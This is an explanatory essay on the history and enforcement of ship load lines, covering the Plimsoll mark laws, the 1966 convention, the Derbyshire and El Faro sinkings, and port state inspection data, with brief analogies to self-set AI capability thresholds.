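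The act adopted an idea from Charles Norwood, a shipowner and MP who had sued Plimsoll over *Our Seamen* and lost. Before a voyage, the owner had to paint a twelve-inch disc with a horizontal line through it on each side of the ship. The centre of the disc showed the greatest depth to which the owner "intends to load the ship for that voyage", in the words of the clause in Hansard. The master had to copy the disc's position into the crew's contract before anyone signed, so that sailors could see what they were agreeing to. The government's draft allowed the owner's agent to move the mark in a foreign port. One shipowner warned that this would make the line "worse than a sham", and Parliament removed the provision.

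Parliament made the arrangement permanent in 1876. The act set the disc's size and fined owners up to £100 for failing to paint it, but did not set its height on the hull. Lloyd's Register Foundation explains that there was still no formula for the height, and the owner chose it. AI companies that choose their own capability thresholds are in a similar position. Glover reports that critics called the owner's load line a farce, and that the senior official at the Board of Trade wanted to abolish it.

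The mark still had some value because it gave the owner, the crew and the customs officer the same written figure, which made it easier to show that a ship sat deeper than its owner had declared. It also standardized how ships were marked, and the ring on a modern hull is almost exactly the size that Parliament chose in 1875.

### Binding tables in 1890

The gap in the law lasted 14 years. In late 1883 Joseph Chamberlain, president of the Board of Trade, appointed a committee under Sir Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the navy. The committee delivered its freeboard tables in a unanimous report in August 1885, only 12 years after the Royal Commission had found experts hopelessly divided. It could start from Lloyd's tables instead of a single ratio.

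The Board of Trade and Lloyd's began using the tables before the law required them. A second Royal Commission, on Loss of Life at Sea, then recommended making them compulsory. According to Hansard, the MP who proposed the 1890 bill said that owners would benefit too, because a fixed line would end their disputes with the Board of Trade over loading. Since 1873 the Board had been able to detain any ship it thought overloaded, and owners could not be sure in advance how an official would judge a ship. A published limit removed much of that uncertainty. The bill's supporters also accepted every change the shipping companies had suggested, according to another debate in Hansard.

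The new act made the disc mark the depth to which it was "lawful to load the ship", and the tables determined the disc's position. The rule covered all British vessels, including those that Lloyd's had already marked.

### Foreign ships and looser tables in 1906

The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book) let the Board of Trade change the 1890 tables without a new act, after considering the views of the classification societies. By March 1906 the Board had approved tables that let some ships load deeper. David Lloyd George, its president, told Parliament that the Board had consulted only the societies (Hansard, 1906). A government spokesman in the House of Lords later said that captains would not be competent to advise on so technical a subject.

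The change allowed between 6 and 12 inches of extra draught. In a Lords debate in June 1907 (Hansard, 1907), Lord Muskerry read letters from ships' officers. One wrote that his old ship now floated seven inches deeper and carried 170 tons more cargo, and that the crew called it a submarine. Another said his company had gained fourteen inches on a sixteen-year-old vessel. Muskerry asked for a list of the ships affected, but the government refused because of the cost. Lord Salisbury complained that Parliament had apparently received no papers explaining the decision.

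Muskerry believed that the government had lowered British standards to match Germany's. Salisbury said he had no grounds for agreeing. The government's explanation in Hansard (1913) was that shipbuilding had improved since officials set the original tables. The two explanations could both be true, because better construction can justify a smaller freeboard and competition can make officials keener to allow it. A later committee found no evidence that the change had increased losses, according to Maritime History of the Great Lakes.

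On 21 December 1906 Parliament passed the *Merchant Shipping Act 1906*, which applied the British load line rules to foreign ships in British ports from a date to be fixed. This answered the owners' old complaint about unfair competition, but the limit foreign ships faced had just become easier to meet. A minister explained in Hansard (1912) that the Board had changed the tables under its existing powers, although some people blamed the act for the deeper loading.

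### The conventions of 1930 and 1966

Britain could regulate ships in its own ports but not voyages between other countries. By 1906 the Foreign Office was seeking an international load line, and its talks with Germany, Norway and Spain looked promising. Governments did not sign the first convention until 5 July 1930. It let tankers, and large steamers built with similar protection against the sea, sail with less freeboard than other ships.

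The 1966 convention extended this bargain to large dry-cargo ships through the B-60 and B-100 categories. Owners could carry more cargo if they paid for stronger hatch covers and better bulkheads. The biggest ships had the most to gain. Under the 1966 tables, B-60 status reduces the required freeboard by up to 8 centimetres for a ship 100 metres long and by up to 82 centimetres for one 300 metres long.

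The convention could come into force only twelve months after fifteen governments had joined, including seven whose countries each had at least a million gross tons of shipping. The small number of countries required made quick progress possible, and the tonnage condition ensured that major shipping nations were among them. The process took a little over two years.

### Who escapes the 1966 rules

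Article 5 exempts warships, fishing vessels, yachts, and ships that sail only on the Great Lakes, the Caspian Sea or certain South American rivers. The convention covers international voyages, so each country makes its own rules for ships that never leave its waters.

Under Article 6, a flag state may also exempt ships that sail between neighbouring ports in different countries, if the governments of those countries agree that the route is sheltered enough to make the rules unreasonable. The same article contains the exemption for novel designs, and it allows a ship that normally makes only domestic voyages to make a single international voyage if it meets safety requirements that the flag state considers adequate.

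Article 9 is broader, allowing a flag state to give a ship "specific approvals for experimental purposes" without setting a safety test for them. The flag state does not need other governments' consent, but it must send details to IMO, which passes them on to those governments. An exemption for a novel design is harder to get, because the countries the ship will visit must find its safety arrangements acceptable.

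Existing ships were probably the largest group to get special treatment in 1966. Under Article 4, a ship already built when the convention took effect for its flag state could follow that state's earlier rules and did not have to increase its freeboard. To use a smaller freeboard under the new tables, it had to meet all the new requirements. The British law of 1890 had been stricter, since it applied to ships already at sea. The 1966 approach made it easier for owners to accept the convention, but a ship built in 1967 that sailed for 25 years could have used its old limit until 1992.

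### How governments change the convention

Article 29 provides three ways to amend the convention. One is for a government to seek unanimous acceptance. Any country that does not reply within three years counts as having agreed, but a single refusal stops the amendment.

The second route is through IMO, where an amendment needs a two-thirds majority in the Maritime Safety Committee and another in the Assembly. Two thirds of the governments in the convention must then formally accept it, and it takes effect a year later. IMO must also hold a special conference if one government asks for it and a third of the others agree, and any amendments it adopts need the same formal acceptance. A government that objects in time can usually stay in the convention without being bound by the change.

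Amendments to the Load Line Convention needed formal acceptance from governments, and a government that didn't respond had the same effect as one that refused. IMO adopted amendments in 1971, 1975, 1979 and 1983, but none came into force because too few governments accepted them.

Under the 1988 Protocol, a government that does not respond to an amendment is counted as accepting it, whereas before it was counted as not accepting. In this procedure, called tacit acceptance, IMO sets a date on which it will treat an amendment as accepted, usually two years after adoption. The amendment takes effect six months later unless a third of the parties reject it. With 161 parties, an amendment would need acceptance from 108 governments under the old method, while blocking one under tacit acceptance would take 54 rejections.

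The protocol still needed governments to join it. It was adopted in November 1988 and entered into force more than eleven years later, on 3 February 2000. Governments therefore got a workable way of updating the rules 29 years after the first failed amendment. The protocol binds only the countries that have joined it.

Governments have since used tacit acceptance to move the edge of the winter zone off southern Africa further south. A ship rounding the Cape can therefore stay in the summer zone on a route where it used to have to load to its winter mark. The 150-metre ship in the earlier calculation can carry 580 tonnes more cargo on that route.

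A change to a zone affects the whole fleet at once, since the zone rules apply to old and new ships alike. Changes to the rules on ship structure reach the fleet much more slowly, because Article 29 of the 1966 convention applies them only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect. Owners can keep using older ships under the old rules until they scrap them.

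## Did load lines make ships safer, and when was the margin too small?

Deaths at sea fell steeply in the century after Britain made load lines binding in 1890, but no published study appears to separate the effect of load lines from everything else that changed. Lloyd's Register says in *Plimsoll at 200* that the number of lives saved is hard to quantify. The clearest evidence that freeboard matters comes from investigations of individual ships, including one that sank while carrying less cargo than the law allowed.

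### Deaths before the limit was binding

In 1884 Joseph Chamberlain gave Parliament a count of violent deaths among British merchant seamen, in wrecks and in accidents on board (Hansard, *Second Reading*).

| Years | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1871–73 | 9,314 |
| 1874–76 | 9,181 |
| 1877–79 | 7,612 |
| 1880–82 | 9,553 |

The drop came just after Parliament made shipowners paint a mark at whatever height they chose, but it did not last. Chamberlain gave the legislation little credit for the drop. He thought Plimsoll's campaign had made owners examine their own conduct for a while.

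Shipowners wanted the comparison to allow for the growth in trade. British steam tonnage more than doubled between 1872 and 1882, so the fleet was moving far more cargo with about the same number of deaths. Chamberlain answered that the danger depends on how long a sailor spends at sea, and by that measure about one seaman in 66 was dying each year at the end of the period. Both sides used the same death figures, so whether shipping looked safer depended on whether deaths were compared with trade or with sailors' time at sea.

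### Deaths after 1890

The longest count of crew deaths for the years after 1890 covers ships carrying British coal. Carter, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of life at sea from shipping British coal since 1890*, combined Lloyd's Register's wreck returns with official inquiries, newspapers and shipwreck databases. They counted crew deaths that followed an accident to the ship, but left out people who fell overboard and most of the war years. The last column below shows their death counts divided by their tonnage figures.

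| Period | Ship accidents | Crew deaths | Coal shipped (million tons) | Deaths per million tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1899 | 680 | 5,432 | 504 | 10.8 |
| 1900–1914 | 649 | 5,315 | 1,167 | 4.6 |
| 1919–1939 | 219 | 1,949 | 1,293 | 1.5 |
| 1946–1980 | 39 | 298 | 863 | 0.3 |

The tonnage records have gaps after 1938, so the last two rates are slightly too high. Even so, the death rate fell by about 97%.

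Load lines may have contributed, but this series cannot show that they did. It begins in the year the tables became binding, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. It also includes foreign ships, which British load line rules did not cover at first.

Carter and colleagues link much of the fall to the change from sail to steam. A royal commission found that one seafarer in 39 died each year on sailing ships between 1875 and 1883, compared with one in 73 across the whole merchant fleet. The deadliest coal route went around Cape Horn to the Pacific coast of the Americas. In the early 1890s, about 300 sailors died on that route for every million tons delivered, roughly 40 times the rate on the British coast. Before 1915, 95% of the ships lost on the route were sailing ships. British coal exports to the Pacific coast of South America largely ended during the First World War, which would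 have lowered the average death rate even if no voyage had become safer.

Other changes overlapped with these. By 1890 Britain also had new rules on officers' competence and on ventilating coal cargoes. Radio spread in the 1920s, so crews could call for help and receive weather warnings. Insurance affected how much care owners took, and Chamberlain quoted a shipping company's claim, in a circular, that fewer ships were lost where owners insured themselves. For the period after 1925, Roberts and Carter (2018), in *Causes and circumstances of maritime casualties and crew fatalities*, credit better navigational aids, rescue services and ship design, along with a decline in small coastal trading.

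The British authorities had good records of shipwrecks and could have studied which of their safety measures worked, but Carter and colleagues found that nobody did so while the coal trade lasted.

### The test that Britain ran by accident

In 1906 the Board of Trade let some ships load deeper, which was the nearest thing to an experiment. If freeboard had a large effect on safety, more ships should have foundered (filled with water and sunk) after the change. Hansard (1912) gives official figures for three years on either side of it, leaving a gap for loading practices to adjust.

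| | 1902–05 | 1908–11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships foundered or missing | 151 | 124 | −18% |
| Crew deaths in those ships | 902 | 1,011 | +12% |
| Ships stranded | 364 | 275 | −24% |
| Average size of fleet (million net tons) | 9.6 | 10.7 | +11% |

Both sides cited figures like these. The government had already told Parliament that the results were "most satisfactory" (Hansard, 1911). It compared 1903–06 with 1907–10 and reported that ship losses had fallen from 201 to 144, and the number of men washed overboard from 257 to 163. Charles Hopkins, a trustee of the seamen's union, blamed deeper loading for an increase in deaths. His figures, published in Hyndman's (1913) pamphlet *The Murdering of British Seamen*, show 230 more deaths in the later period, but passengers accounted for 224 of these, most of them on a handful of ships.

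The loss of a few large ships also accounts for the rise in crew deaths in the official table. The Waratah, the Loodiana and the Abhona lost 311 crew between them. Without those three and the one large loss that the table notes for the earlier period, crew deaths fall from 839 in the earlier period to 700 in the later one.

Strandings are a rough control, because ships don't usually run aground for lack of freeboard. Strandings fell faster than founderings, as one would expect if ships were becoming safer overall while deeper loading cancelled part of the gain. But the difference is small enough to be chance. With so few losses a year, even a harmful change in the limit could have gone unnoticed for a long time.

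### The Derbyshire

The Derbyshire was a British bulk carrier 294 metres long and four years old. In July 1980 it left Canada for Japan with 157,000 tonnes of iron ore concentrate. It sank south of Japan in Typhoon Orchid on the night of 9–10 September, killing everyone aboard, 42 crew members and two of their wives.

An official investigation in 1989 could conclude only that the forces of nature had probably overwhelmed the ship. In 1994, a search sponsored by the International Transport Workers' Federation found the wreck more than four kilometres down. The government later reopened the investigation in the High Court. *The Derbyshire Re-opened Formal Investigation* (van Griethuysen, 2001), written by one of the judge's technical advisers, describes the findings.

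The ship was legally loaded. It had the reduced freeboard of a B-60, and its average draught was 0.45 metres less than the maximum. The master also reasonably kept to his course, because forecasts put the typhoon's 50-knot winds within 60 nautical miles of its centre. They actually extended about 250 nautical miles.

The flooding began at the bow, where waves broke ventilators on the foredeck and water filled a storeroom below. Water probably also entered a ballast tank through damaged air pipes. As the bow sank lower, heavier seas came aboard and the cover of the foremost cargo hatch collapsed. Other covers then gave way, and the ship sank after three holds had flooded. An earlier report had blamed the crew for leaving a small hatch unsecured. The judge rejected that explanation because the broken ventilators could account for the water, and ventilators had failed before on this ship and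 its sisters.

The Derbyshire's hatch covers met the 1966 rules, which set a design load of 1.71 metres of seawater and a safety factor of 4.25. Investigators calculated that the foremost cover would collapse under 4.2 metres, not the more than seven metres implied by those figures, so the real factor was just under 2.5. The rules applied the factor to the steel's breaking strength, but a cover can bend and buckle long before the steel breaks. They did not require designers to calculate the load at which that would happen.

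To find out what loads the waves had produced, researchers in the Netherlands tested a model of the ship in a reconstruction of the storm. The highest waves were probably about 20 metres, and the dominant ones were about as long as the ship, which made it pitch violently. The table gives the resulting chance that the foremost cover would fail during the typhoon, with the ship moving at 2 knots.

| Freeboard lost at the bow | Waves as estimated | Waves 10% higher |
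|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% |
| 0.4 m (storeroom flooded) | 0% | 42% |
| 1.1 m (ballast tank flooded) | 43% | – |
| 1.5 m (both flooded) | 93% | 100% |

The estimate of wave height was accurate only to about 10%. The ship could therefore have been almost safe or almost certain to be lost, depending on differences that nobody on board could have measured.

The risk rises so abruptly because a ship in a long storm is hit by hundreds of waves. If each of 500 waves has one chance in 100,000 of breaking the cover, the chance that the cover breaks is about 0.5%. If each has one chance in 1,000, it is 39%. The model tests were too short to record many extreme loads, so a statistician had to extrapolate from the smaller ones.

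TradeWinds quotes the judge as finding the 1966 rules "seriously deficient" for B-60 ships of about this size. Cancelling the B-60 allowance would have added 0.76 metres of freeboard, but van Griethuysen reports that this alone would not have made up for the weak hatch covers. Strengthening the two foremost covers to withstand about 10 metres of water would have cost less than 1% of the ship's price. Designers had apparently felt that ships this large were "above the weather".

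### El Faro

The American cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015 and sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October. All 33 people aboard died, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*. The ship had a load line, but the Convention did not govern the voyage because it was domestic.

The ship had been designed for cargo that rolls aboard on wheels. In 2005–06 its owners converted it to carry containers as well, which lowered its freeboard by more than two feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2017). The Coast Guard had first classed the work as a "major conversion", which would have required the owners to bring the ship up to current safety standards, but it reversed that decision in 2004.

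A passage quoted in a gCaptain forum thread, *The Clock Is Ticking*, argues against judging a ship's capacity by counting containers: "Only the load line is the measure of capacity." But El Faro's conversion also changed its load line, so the ship could be loaded deeper without breaching the limit. According to Professional Mariner, Coast Guard investigators concluded that the deeper draught, together with a nearly full load and little spare stability, made the ship more vulnerable to flooding in heavy weather.

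gCaptain's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of El Faro Sinking* describes how the water got in. It came through openings in a partly enclosed deck, pooled on the starboard side as the ship leaned over, and poured through an open hatch into a hold. Cars in the hold broke loose and probably ruptured a pipe that carried seawater for firefighting. Water may then have entered faster than the pumps could remove it. The bridge had no indicator to show that the hatch was open.

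The ventilation openings to El Faro's holds probably stayed open throughout. The NTSB found that the ship's inspection certificate required the crew to ventilate the holds at sea, while the stability standards assumed that the same openings were closed. A crew that followed the certificate therefore violated an assumption behind the stability calculations.

The master also took the ship too close to the hurricane. He did not download the weather data sent at 11 p.m. on the last night, and did not act when two of his officers reported that the storm was getting worse and suggested turning south. More freeboard would have given the ship more time, which it would not have needed if he had stayed away from the storm.

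### How long the Derbyshire's lesson took to become law

IMO adopted stronger hatch rules in June 2003, nearly 23 years after the Derbyshire sank, and they took effect in January 2005. Much of the delay came before anyone knew why the ship sank. After the judge reported in November 2000, governments took less than three years to agree on the amendments.

Classification societies had acted sooner, after a series of bulk carrier losses in the 1990s. Their international association set a higher standard for forward hatch covers on ships built after 1 July 1998. The standard would have raised the design load for the Derbyshire's foremost hatch from 1.71 to 5.5 metres of water, but it also halved the safety factor against permanent bending. Van Griethuysen calculates that a cover built to this standard would have collapsed under 6.9 to 8.3 metres of water. That was probably strong enough for Typhoon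 Orchid, but perhaps not for a stronger typhoon. Tests in 2001 showed that the standard's formula still underestimated the most extreme loads on the largest bulk carriers by 10–30%.

The 2003 amendments increased the loads that designers must assume for hatch covers, especially near the bow, and set still higher loads for ships with reduced freeboard. The 1966 rules had allowed B-60 ships less freeboard without requiring their hatch covers to withstand more water than those of ordinary Type B ships. The amendments also replaced the formula for bow height. The old formula used only the ship's length and fullness, while the new one also uses its draught and the shape of the forward part of its waterline. Most Type B ships must now also have a minimum reserve of buoyancy at the bow.

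The judge had wanted stronger covers on existing ships too, and TradeWinds counted 476 bulk carriers that his proposal would have affected. A year later, IMO and the classification societies were still arguing over whether replacing the covers was worth the cost.

Bulk carriers have become much safer since. The industry association Intercargo counted about 74 deaths a year in the 1990s and 49 a year in the 2000s, according to TradeWinds. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Bulker Casualties Decline While Liquefaction and Flooding Remain Key Risks* reports that Intercargo counted 71 deaths in total for the decade to 2026, or about seven a year. The hatch rules can explain only part of this decline. The classification societies blamed most of the 1990s losses on corroded sides and weak bulkheads, and they tightened the standards for those too, including on existing ships.

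### Four ways a limit can fail

A load line can fail to protect a ship for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone breaches the limit | The overloaded Baltic ship in Plimsoll's *Our Seamen* | Inspection and penalties |
| The margin is too small | Derbyshire's hatch covers | A stricter rule |
| A protection assumed in the calculation is absent | El Faro's open ventilators | Checks on the ship as the crew actually runs it |
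| The master treats compliance as proof of safety | Hard to document | Training, and authority for officers to object |

Plimsoll's Baltic ship sailed before Britain had a binding limit, but it was loaded far deeper than Lloyd's rule allowed, so an inspector could have stopped it before it left port. An inspector would have passed the Derbyshire because it complied with the rule that applied to it, but that rule was wrong. Likewise, better enforcement cannot make up for an AI capability limit set too close to the danger threshold.

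Small ships that sank often lacked proper stowage. Roberts and Carter identified 25 British coastal cargo ships that foundered or capsized with loss of life over about 70 years, and shifting cargo was a main cause or a contributing factor in 15 of them. The Derbyshire also sank partly because it lacked a protection other than freeboard. Its freeboard was set on the assumption that the bow was watertight, but its ventilators could not withstand the waves.

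It is much harder to show that a master relied on compliance, because the evidence is usually lost with the ship. El Faro's master took a serious risk with the weather, but the investigators' findings concern old forecasts and ignored warnings, not reliance on the load line. William Rathbone predicted in 1876 that an official mark would make people careless. His prediction is plausible, but neither of these losses confirms it.

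### Do limits become targets?

A legal maximum may encourage owners to load right up to it. The officers' letters about the 1906 change suggest that some did.

People may also respond to a safety rule by taking more risks elsewhere. *Safety regulation at sea* (2000) examines a British ban on carrying cargo on deck, which Parliament passed in 1839 and repealed in 1862. Using data from 1850 to 1872, it concludes that the ban increased losses. The reason is less certain than the result, but owners may have hired smaller crews or made up the lost revenue in more dangerous ways.

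A load limit restrains the worst owners even if it tempts careful ones to load deeper. Suppose a ship loaded to its mark has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost on a voyage, and the risk doubles with every extra 30 centimetres of draught. Without a limit, half the owners load 60 centimetres deeper than the mark and half load 60 centimetres shallower, so the average risk is 2.1 in 10,000. If a law then brings every ship exactly to the mark, the average falls to 1 in 10,000, even though half the fleet is loading deeper than before.

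If only one owner in ten had been overloading, the average risk before the law would have been 0.6 in 10,000, and moving everyone to the mark would have made the fleet more dangerous. On these assumptions, the move would have made the fleet safer only if more than one owner in five had been overloading, and nobody in the 1870s knew the true proportion.

Some owners load less than the mark allows. A ship with a light cargo fills its holds before it reaches its maximum draught, and even the Derbyshire, with one of the densest cargoes, sailed 0.45 metres short of its maximum. But a regulator cannot count on ships being loaded below the mark. The Derbyshire's investigators also tested the ship at its full permitted draught, with no flooding at the bow, and found a very significant risk of a wave breaking the hatch cover once the significant wave height (the average height of the highest third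 of waves) reached 12 metres. That was only about 10% above the conditions in which the ship was lost, and well below the worst that typhoons produce.

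## Who enforces the loading limit, and how well?

The flag state certifies a ship's load line, and the countries whose ports it visits check that the ship keeps to it. Checking whether a ship is overloaded is quick and cheap. Enforcement is weaker against owners who keep changing flags, and weakest against ships that sail under a false flag and stay away from ports that would inspect them.

### Survey and certificate

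Before a ship like the 150-metre dry-cargo ship in the earlier calculation enters service, its flag state must survey all the structure and equipment that the treaty covers. Under Article 13 of the *1966 International Convention on Load Lines*, the government may use its own officers, surveyors it nominates, or an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society such as Lloyd's Register or the Norwegian society DNV. Either way, the flag state "fully guarantees the completeness and efficiency" of the work.

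The certificate is valid for up to five years. Every country must copy the treaty's model form exactly and add a translation if the original is in neither English nor French, so an officer in any port knows where to find the summer freeboard on the page.

Each year, within three months of the certificate's anniversary, a surveyor inspects the ship for alterations to the hull or superstructures that would change the freeboard. The surveyor also checks the protection of openings, the guard rails, the drainage openings in the bulwarks and the crew's access to their quarters. The ship must also have a full survey at least every five years. If the new certificate isn't ready in time, the surveyor may extend the old one by up to five months, as long as nothing affecting the freeboard has changed.

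The flag state approves any structural alterations between surveys. It must cancel the certificate if the fittings fall into disrepair, if nobody has recorded the annual inspection on it, or if the hull becomes too weak to be safe. The certificate also lapses when the ship moves to another flag.

### The check in port

Other governments in the treaty must accept the certificate as if they had issued it, so a port officer doesn't repeat the freeboard calculation. If a ship has a valid certificate, Article 21 of the IMO treaty limits the officer to checking whether the ship is loaded deeper than the certificate allows, whether the marks are in the positions the certificate specifies, and whether alterations or neglected fittings have made the ship "manifestly unfit to proceed to sea" without danger to life. An officer who intervenes must immediately inform the flag state's consul or diplomatic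 representative in writing.

Suppose the example ship arrives in northern Europe from Santos in January. Its winter limit is a draught of 9.4 metres, so the winter mark should be 2.6 metres below the deck. The officer can measure that distance with a tape and see from the quay whether the mark is under water. If the port is on a river, the officer also has to allow for the density of the water. In brackish water with a density of 1.010, the ship may use part of its fresh-water allowance of 21 centimetres:

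(1.025 − 1.010) / 0.025 × 21 = 12.6 centimetres

The winter mark may therefore be up to about 13 centimetres under water. Checking this takes a few minutes with a sample of dock water. Specialists needed hull plans, freeboard tables and flooding calculations to decide where the mark belonged, but they had to do this only once, and officers in every port can use the result.

The mark shows only how deep the ship is floating at the time of the check. In the earlier example, the ship could leave Santos with a draught of 9.52 metres and still meet the winter limit two weeks later. If it left at 9.57 metres, it would enter the winter zone at 9.45 metres, 5 centimetres too deep. After another week of burning fuel, it would reach northern Europe at about 9.39 metres, within the limit. An officer there could not detect the earlier breach from the mark, though an officer in Santos who asked about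 the route could have foreseen it.

Checking hatches and ventilators takes longer, because the officer has to go aboard and may need to see them working. The Convention also lets the officer act on what they find only if the ship is manifestly unfit to sail. Port states have wider powers under other treaties on fire safety, life-saving equipment, pollution and working conditions, and officers usually check compliance with several of these treaties in one visit.

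The port state can detain a seriously deficient ship, which means forbidding it to sail until it can do so safely. A detained ship earns nothing, so its owner has a strong reason to make repairs quickly.

The 1966 treaty had few provisions for ships from countries that had not joined it. These ships could not hold a load line certificate, and Article 22 only denied them the treaty's privileges. The 1988 Protocol requires its parties to apply the rules to these ships as far as necessary so that they get no more favourable treatment than ships from member countries. Owners therefore cannot escape the load line in those parties' ports by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty. Britain had applied the same principle to foreign ships in its ports in 1906.

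### What inspectors found in 2025

A single port state sees a ship only occasionally, so port states share their inspection results. Fourteen European countries began coordinating their inspections in 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. Paris MoU (2026) describes port state control as a way to enforce the rules where the owner and the flag state have failed to. The Tokyo MOU coordinates inspections in the Asia-Pacific, and there are seven other regional groups. The figures below come from Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) and Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

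| 2025 | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found any deficiency | 60% | 65% |
| Load line deficiencies | 2,637 | 6,651 |
| Load line deficiencies per 100 inspections | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Detentions for all causes | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detentions as a share of inspections | 4.18% | 3.53% |

Most ships therefore had defects, but few had defects serious enough for officers to stop them sailing. The published totals do not show how many ships were overloaded, because the Tokyo MOU's load line category, "water/weathertight conditions", includes faults in a ship's fittings as well as in its loading. Defective ventilators, air pipes and casings were the fourth most common type of deficiency leading to detention in the region, with 138 cases. The sea first got into the Derbyshire through ventilators, so these inspections can catch a fault that matters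 in a storm even when the ship is floating at a legal draught.

Tokyo MOU reports that these weathertightness deficiencies have increased over several years, and blames a lack of effective maintenance. But most of the increase came from more inspections, because the rate of load line deficiencies changed little, from 18.5 per 100 inspections in 2023 to 19.0 in 2024 and 18.7 in 2025.

In the Paris MoU region, officers detained ships in about 3% of inspections in 2019 and more than 4% in 2025. The rate for bulk carriers rose from 3.61% in 2023 to 5.38% in 2025. The Paris MoU found no single area of the rules that explained the overall rise, and warned that standards might be slipping. Officers could also have become better at choosing which ships to inspect, so the detention rate is an uncertain measure of the whole fleet's condition.

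### Do inspections prevent accidents?

Inspectors go first to the ships they think are dangerous, so inspected ships may have more accidents than others even if every inspection makes a ship safer. Serious accidents are also rare. If one uninspected ship in 1,000 is lost each year and an inspection cuts that risk by a tenth, we should expect ten losses in a year among 10,000 uninspected ships and nine among 10,000 similar inspected ones. Chance alone could easily produce a larger difference.

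Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, used logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the probability of an event. They could measure an effect of inspections on very serious casualties, but not on serious or less serious ones. This is some evidence that inspections matter for the worst accidents, but the analysis covers inspections as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the load line check.

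In *Ship inspection strategies*, Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) used data on more than 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, along with inspection and casualty records. They concluded that port states could make shipping considerably safer by giving more weight to each ship's accident risk when choosing which ships to inspect.

According to Heij, inspection protocols are based on the assumption that ships with a high risk of detention also have a high risk of future incidents. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019) reports a very low correlation between the two risks, possibly because officers detain ships for many faults, such as defective fire pumps, that have little to do with running aground or colliding. Detention may also weaken the correlation by forcing owners to make repairs. A ship's detention record is a poor substitute for its accident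 record, and Heij and Knapp got better predictions by combining the two.

Knapp and Heij (2019), in *Improved strategies for the maritime industry to target vessels for inspection*, used data covering the world fleet to estimate that better targeting could reduce false negatives by 14–27% compared with random selection. False negatives here are ships that an inspection policy passes over and that then have an incident. If random selection missed 100 such ships, the improved method would miss between 73 and 86. Port states don't choose ships at random, so the gain over their present methods could be smaller. Finding more of the risky ships would prevent accidents only if inspectors then got the faults corrected.

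### Owners who choose a lenient flag

Some countries register ships whose owners have no other connection to the country, a practice critics call offering flags of convenience. A registry earns fees from each ship, and it may attract more ships by scrutinizing them less. The business is large, with ships registered in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounting for 52% of inspections in the Tokyo region in 2025 and 35% in the Paris region.

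Foreign ownership doesn't necessarily mean poor standards, however. Between 2023 and 2025, officers in the Tokyo region detained 2.7% of the Marshall Islands ships they inspected, 3.5% of Liberian ships and 4.5% of Panamanian ones, compared with 3.7% of British ships. The worst registries were much smaller, with rates of 21% for Togo and 24% for Cameroon.

Port states publish these records to put pressure on registries. Both regional groups rank flags by detentions over three years, using a formula that allows for chance. In the Tokyo region, a flag falls into the low-performance group if it has more detentions than this limit, where N is its number of inspections:

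0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

The formula starts from an acceptable detention rate of 7% and adds a margin for chance. Ships flying Cameroon's flag were inspected 218 times, so the acceptable rate would give about 15 detentions. The margin raises the limit to 22, but Cameroon had 52 detentions. A similar calculation with the margin subtracted determines which flags belong in the high-performance group.

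Port states use the ranking to decide which ships to inspect. In the Paris region, a ship can count as low risk only if its flag is on the "white list" of good performers and has undergone an IMO audit. The Paris group can also ban a ship from its ports. It imposed 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, 33 of them for repeated detentions.

The ten flags on the Paris "black list" accounted for 5% of inspections in 2025 but 20% of detentions. Part of that difference arises because the 2025 detentions were also used to determine which flags went on the list. Still, the list points to a small group of ships with many faults. Paris MoU reports that the number of poorly performing flags remains lower than before the pandemic.

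The lists are more lenient toward middling flags. Officers in the Paris region detained 5.9% of the Panamanian ships they inspected over the three years, well above the regional average of about 4%. Panama is still on the white list because the formula compares flags with the fixed rate of 7%, not with the average. The Paris group plans to introduce a new method in July 2027, and the Tokyo group will follow in January 2028.

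An owner whose ships attract attention can also switch flags. Each month, Tokyo MOU lists the ships that officers have detained at least three times in the previous twelve months. In 2025 it named 52 ships, at least 20 of which had been detained under more than one flag. One appeared under the flags of Belize, Panama and Tanzania, and under two names. Article 19 requires a new load line certificate after each change of flag, but that is little protection if the new registry is as lax as the old one.

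The monthly list identifies each ship by its IMO number, which stays with the hull, so inspectors can follow the ship through changes of name and flag. The Tokyo group also decided to publish the records of shipping companies from January 2026. These measures make it harder for an owner to hide a bad record, but they don't necessarily take the ship out of service. The Sea Opera, registered in Cameroon, was on the list every month of 2025.

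Article 23 of the 1966 Convention requires governments to send IMO the relevant findings of their accident investigations, but bars IMO from identifying the ship or its nationality in its reports on them. The Paris group, by contrast, now publishes inspection results for individual ships, so a company can look up a ship's record before hiring it.

### Societies paid by the owners they certify

A shipowner normally chooses a classification society and pays its fees. Societies issue certificates on behalf of governments, but a strict one may lose customers to a more lenient one. The Convention addresses this by holding the flag state fully responsible for the certificate. That gives a careful government a reason to supervise its societies, but does little where the government is careless too.

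As a second check, port states record when they hold a society responsible for a fault that led to a detention. The Paris figures for 2023–2025 differ widely between societies.

| Society | Inspections of ships it certified | Detentions it was responsible for | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
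| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |

The rates for the two smaller societies are based on few cases, but the gap is too wide to be mainly due to chance. Since owners pay large and small societies alike, these payments alone cannot explain the difference. A large society probably has more to lose from a bad reputation, because insurers, cargo owners and governments rely on its certificates. The large societies have sometimes been stricter than the treaty. For example, their association strengthened the rules for forward hatch covers five years before IMO did.

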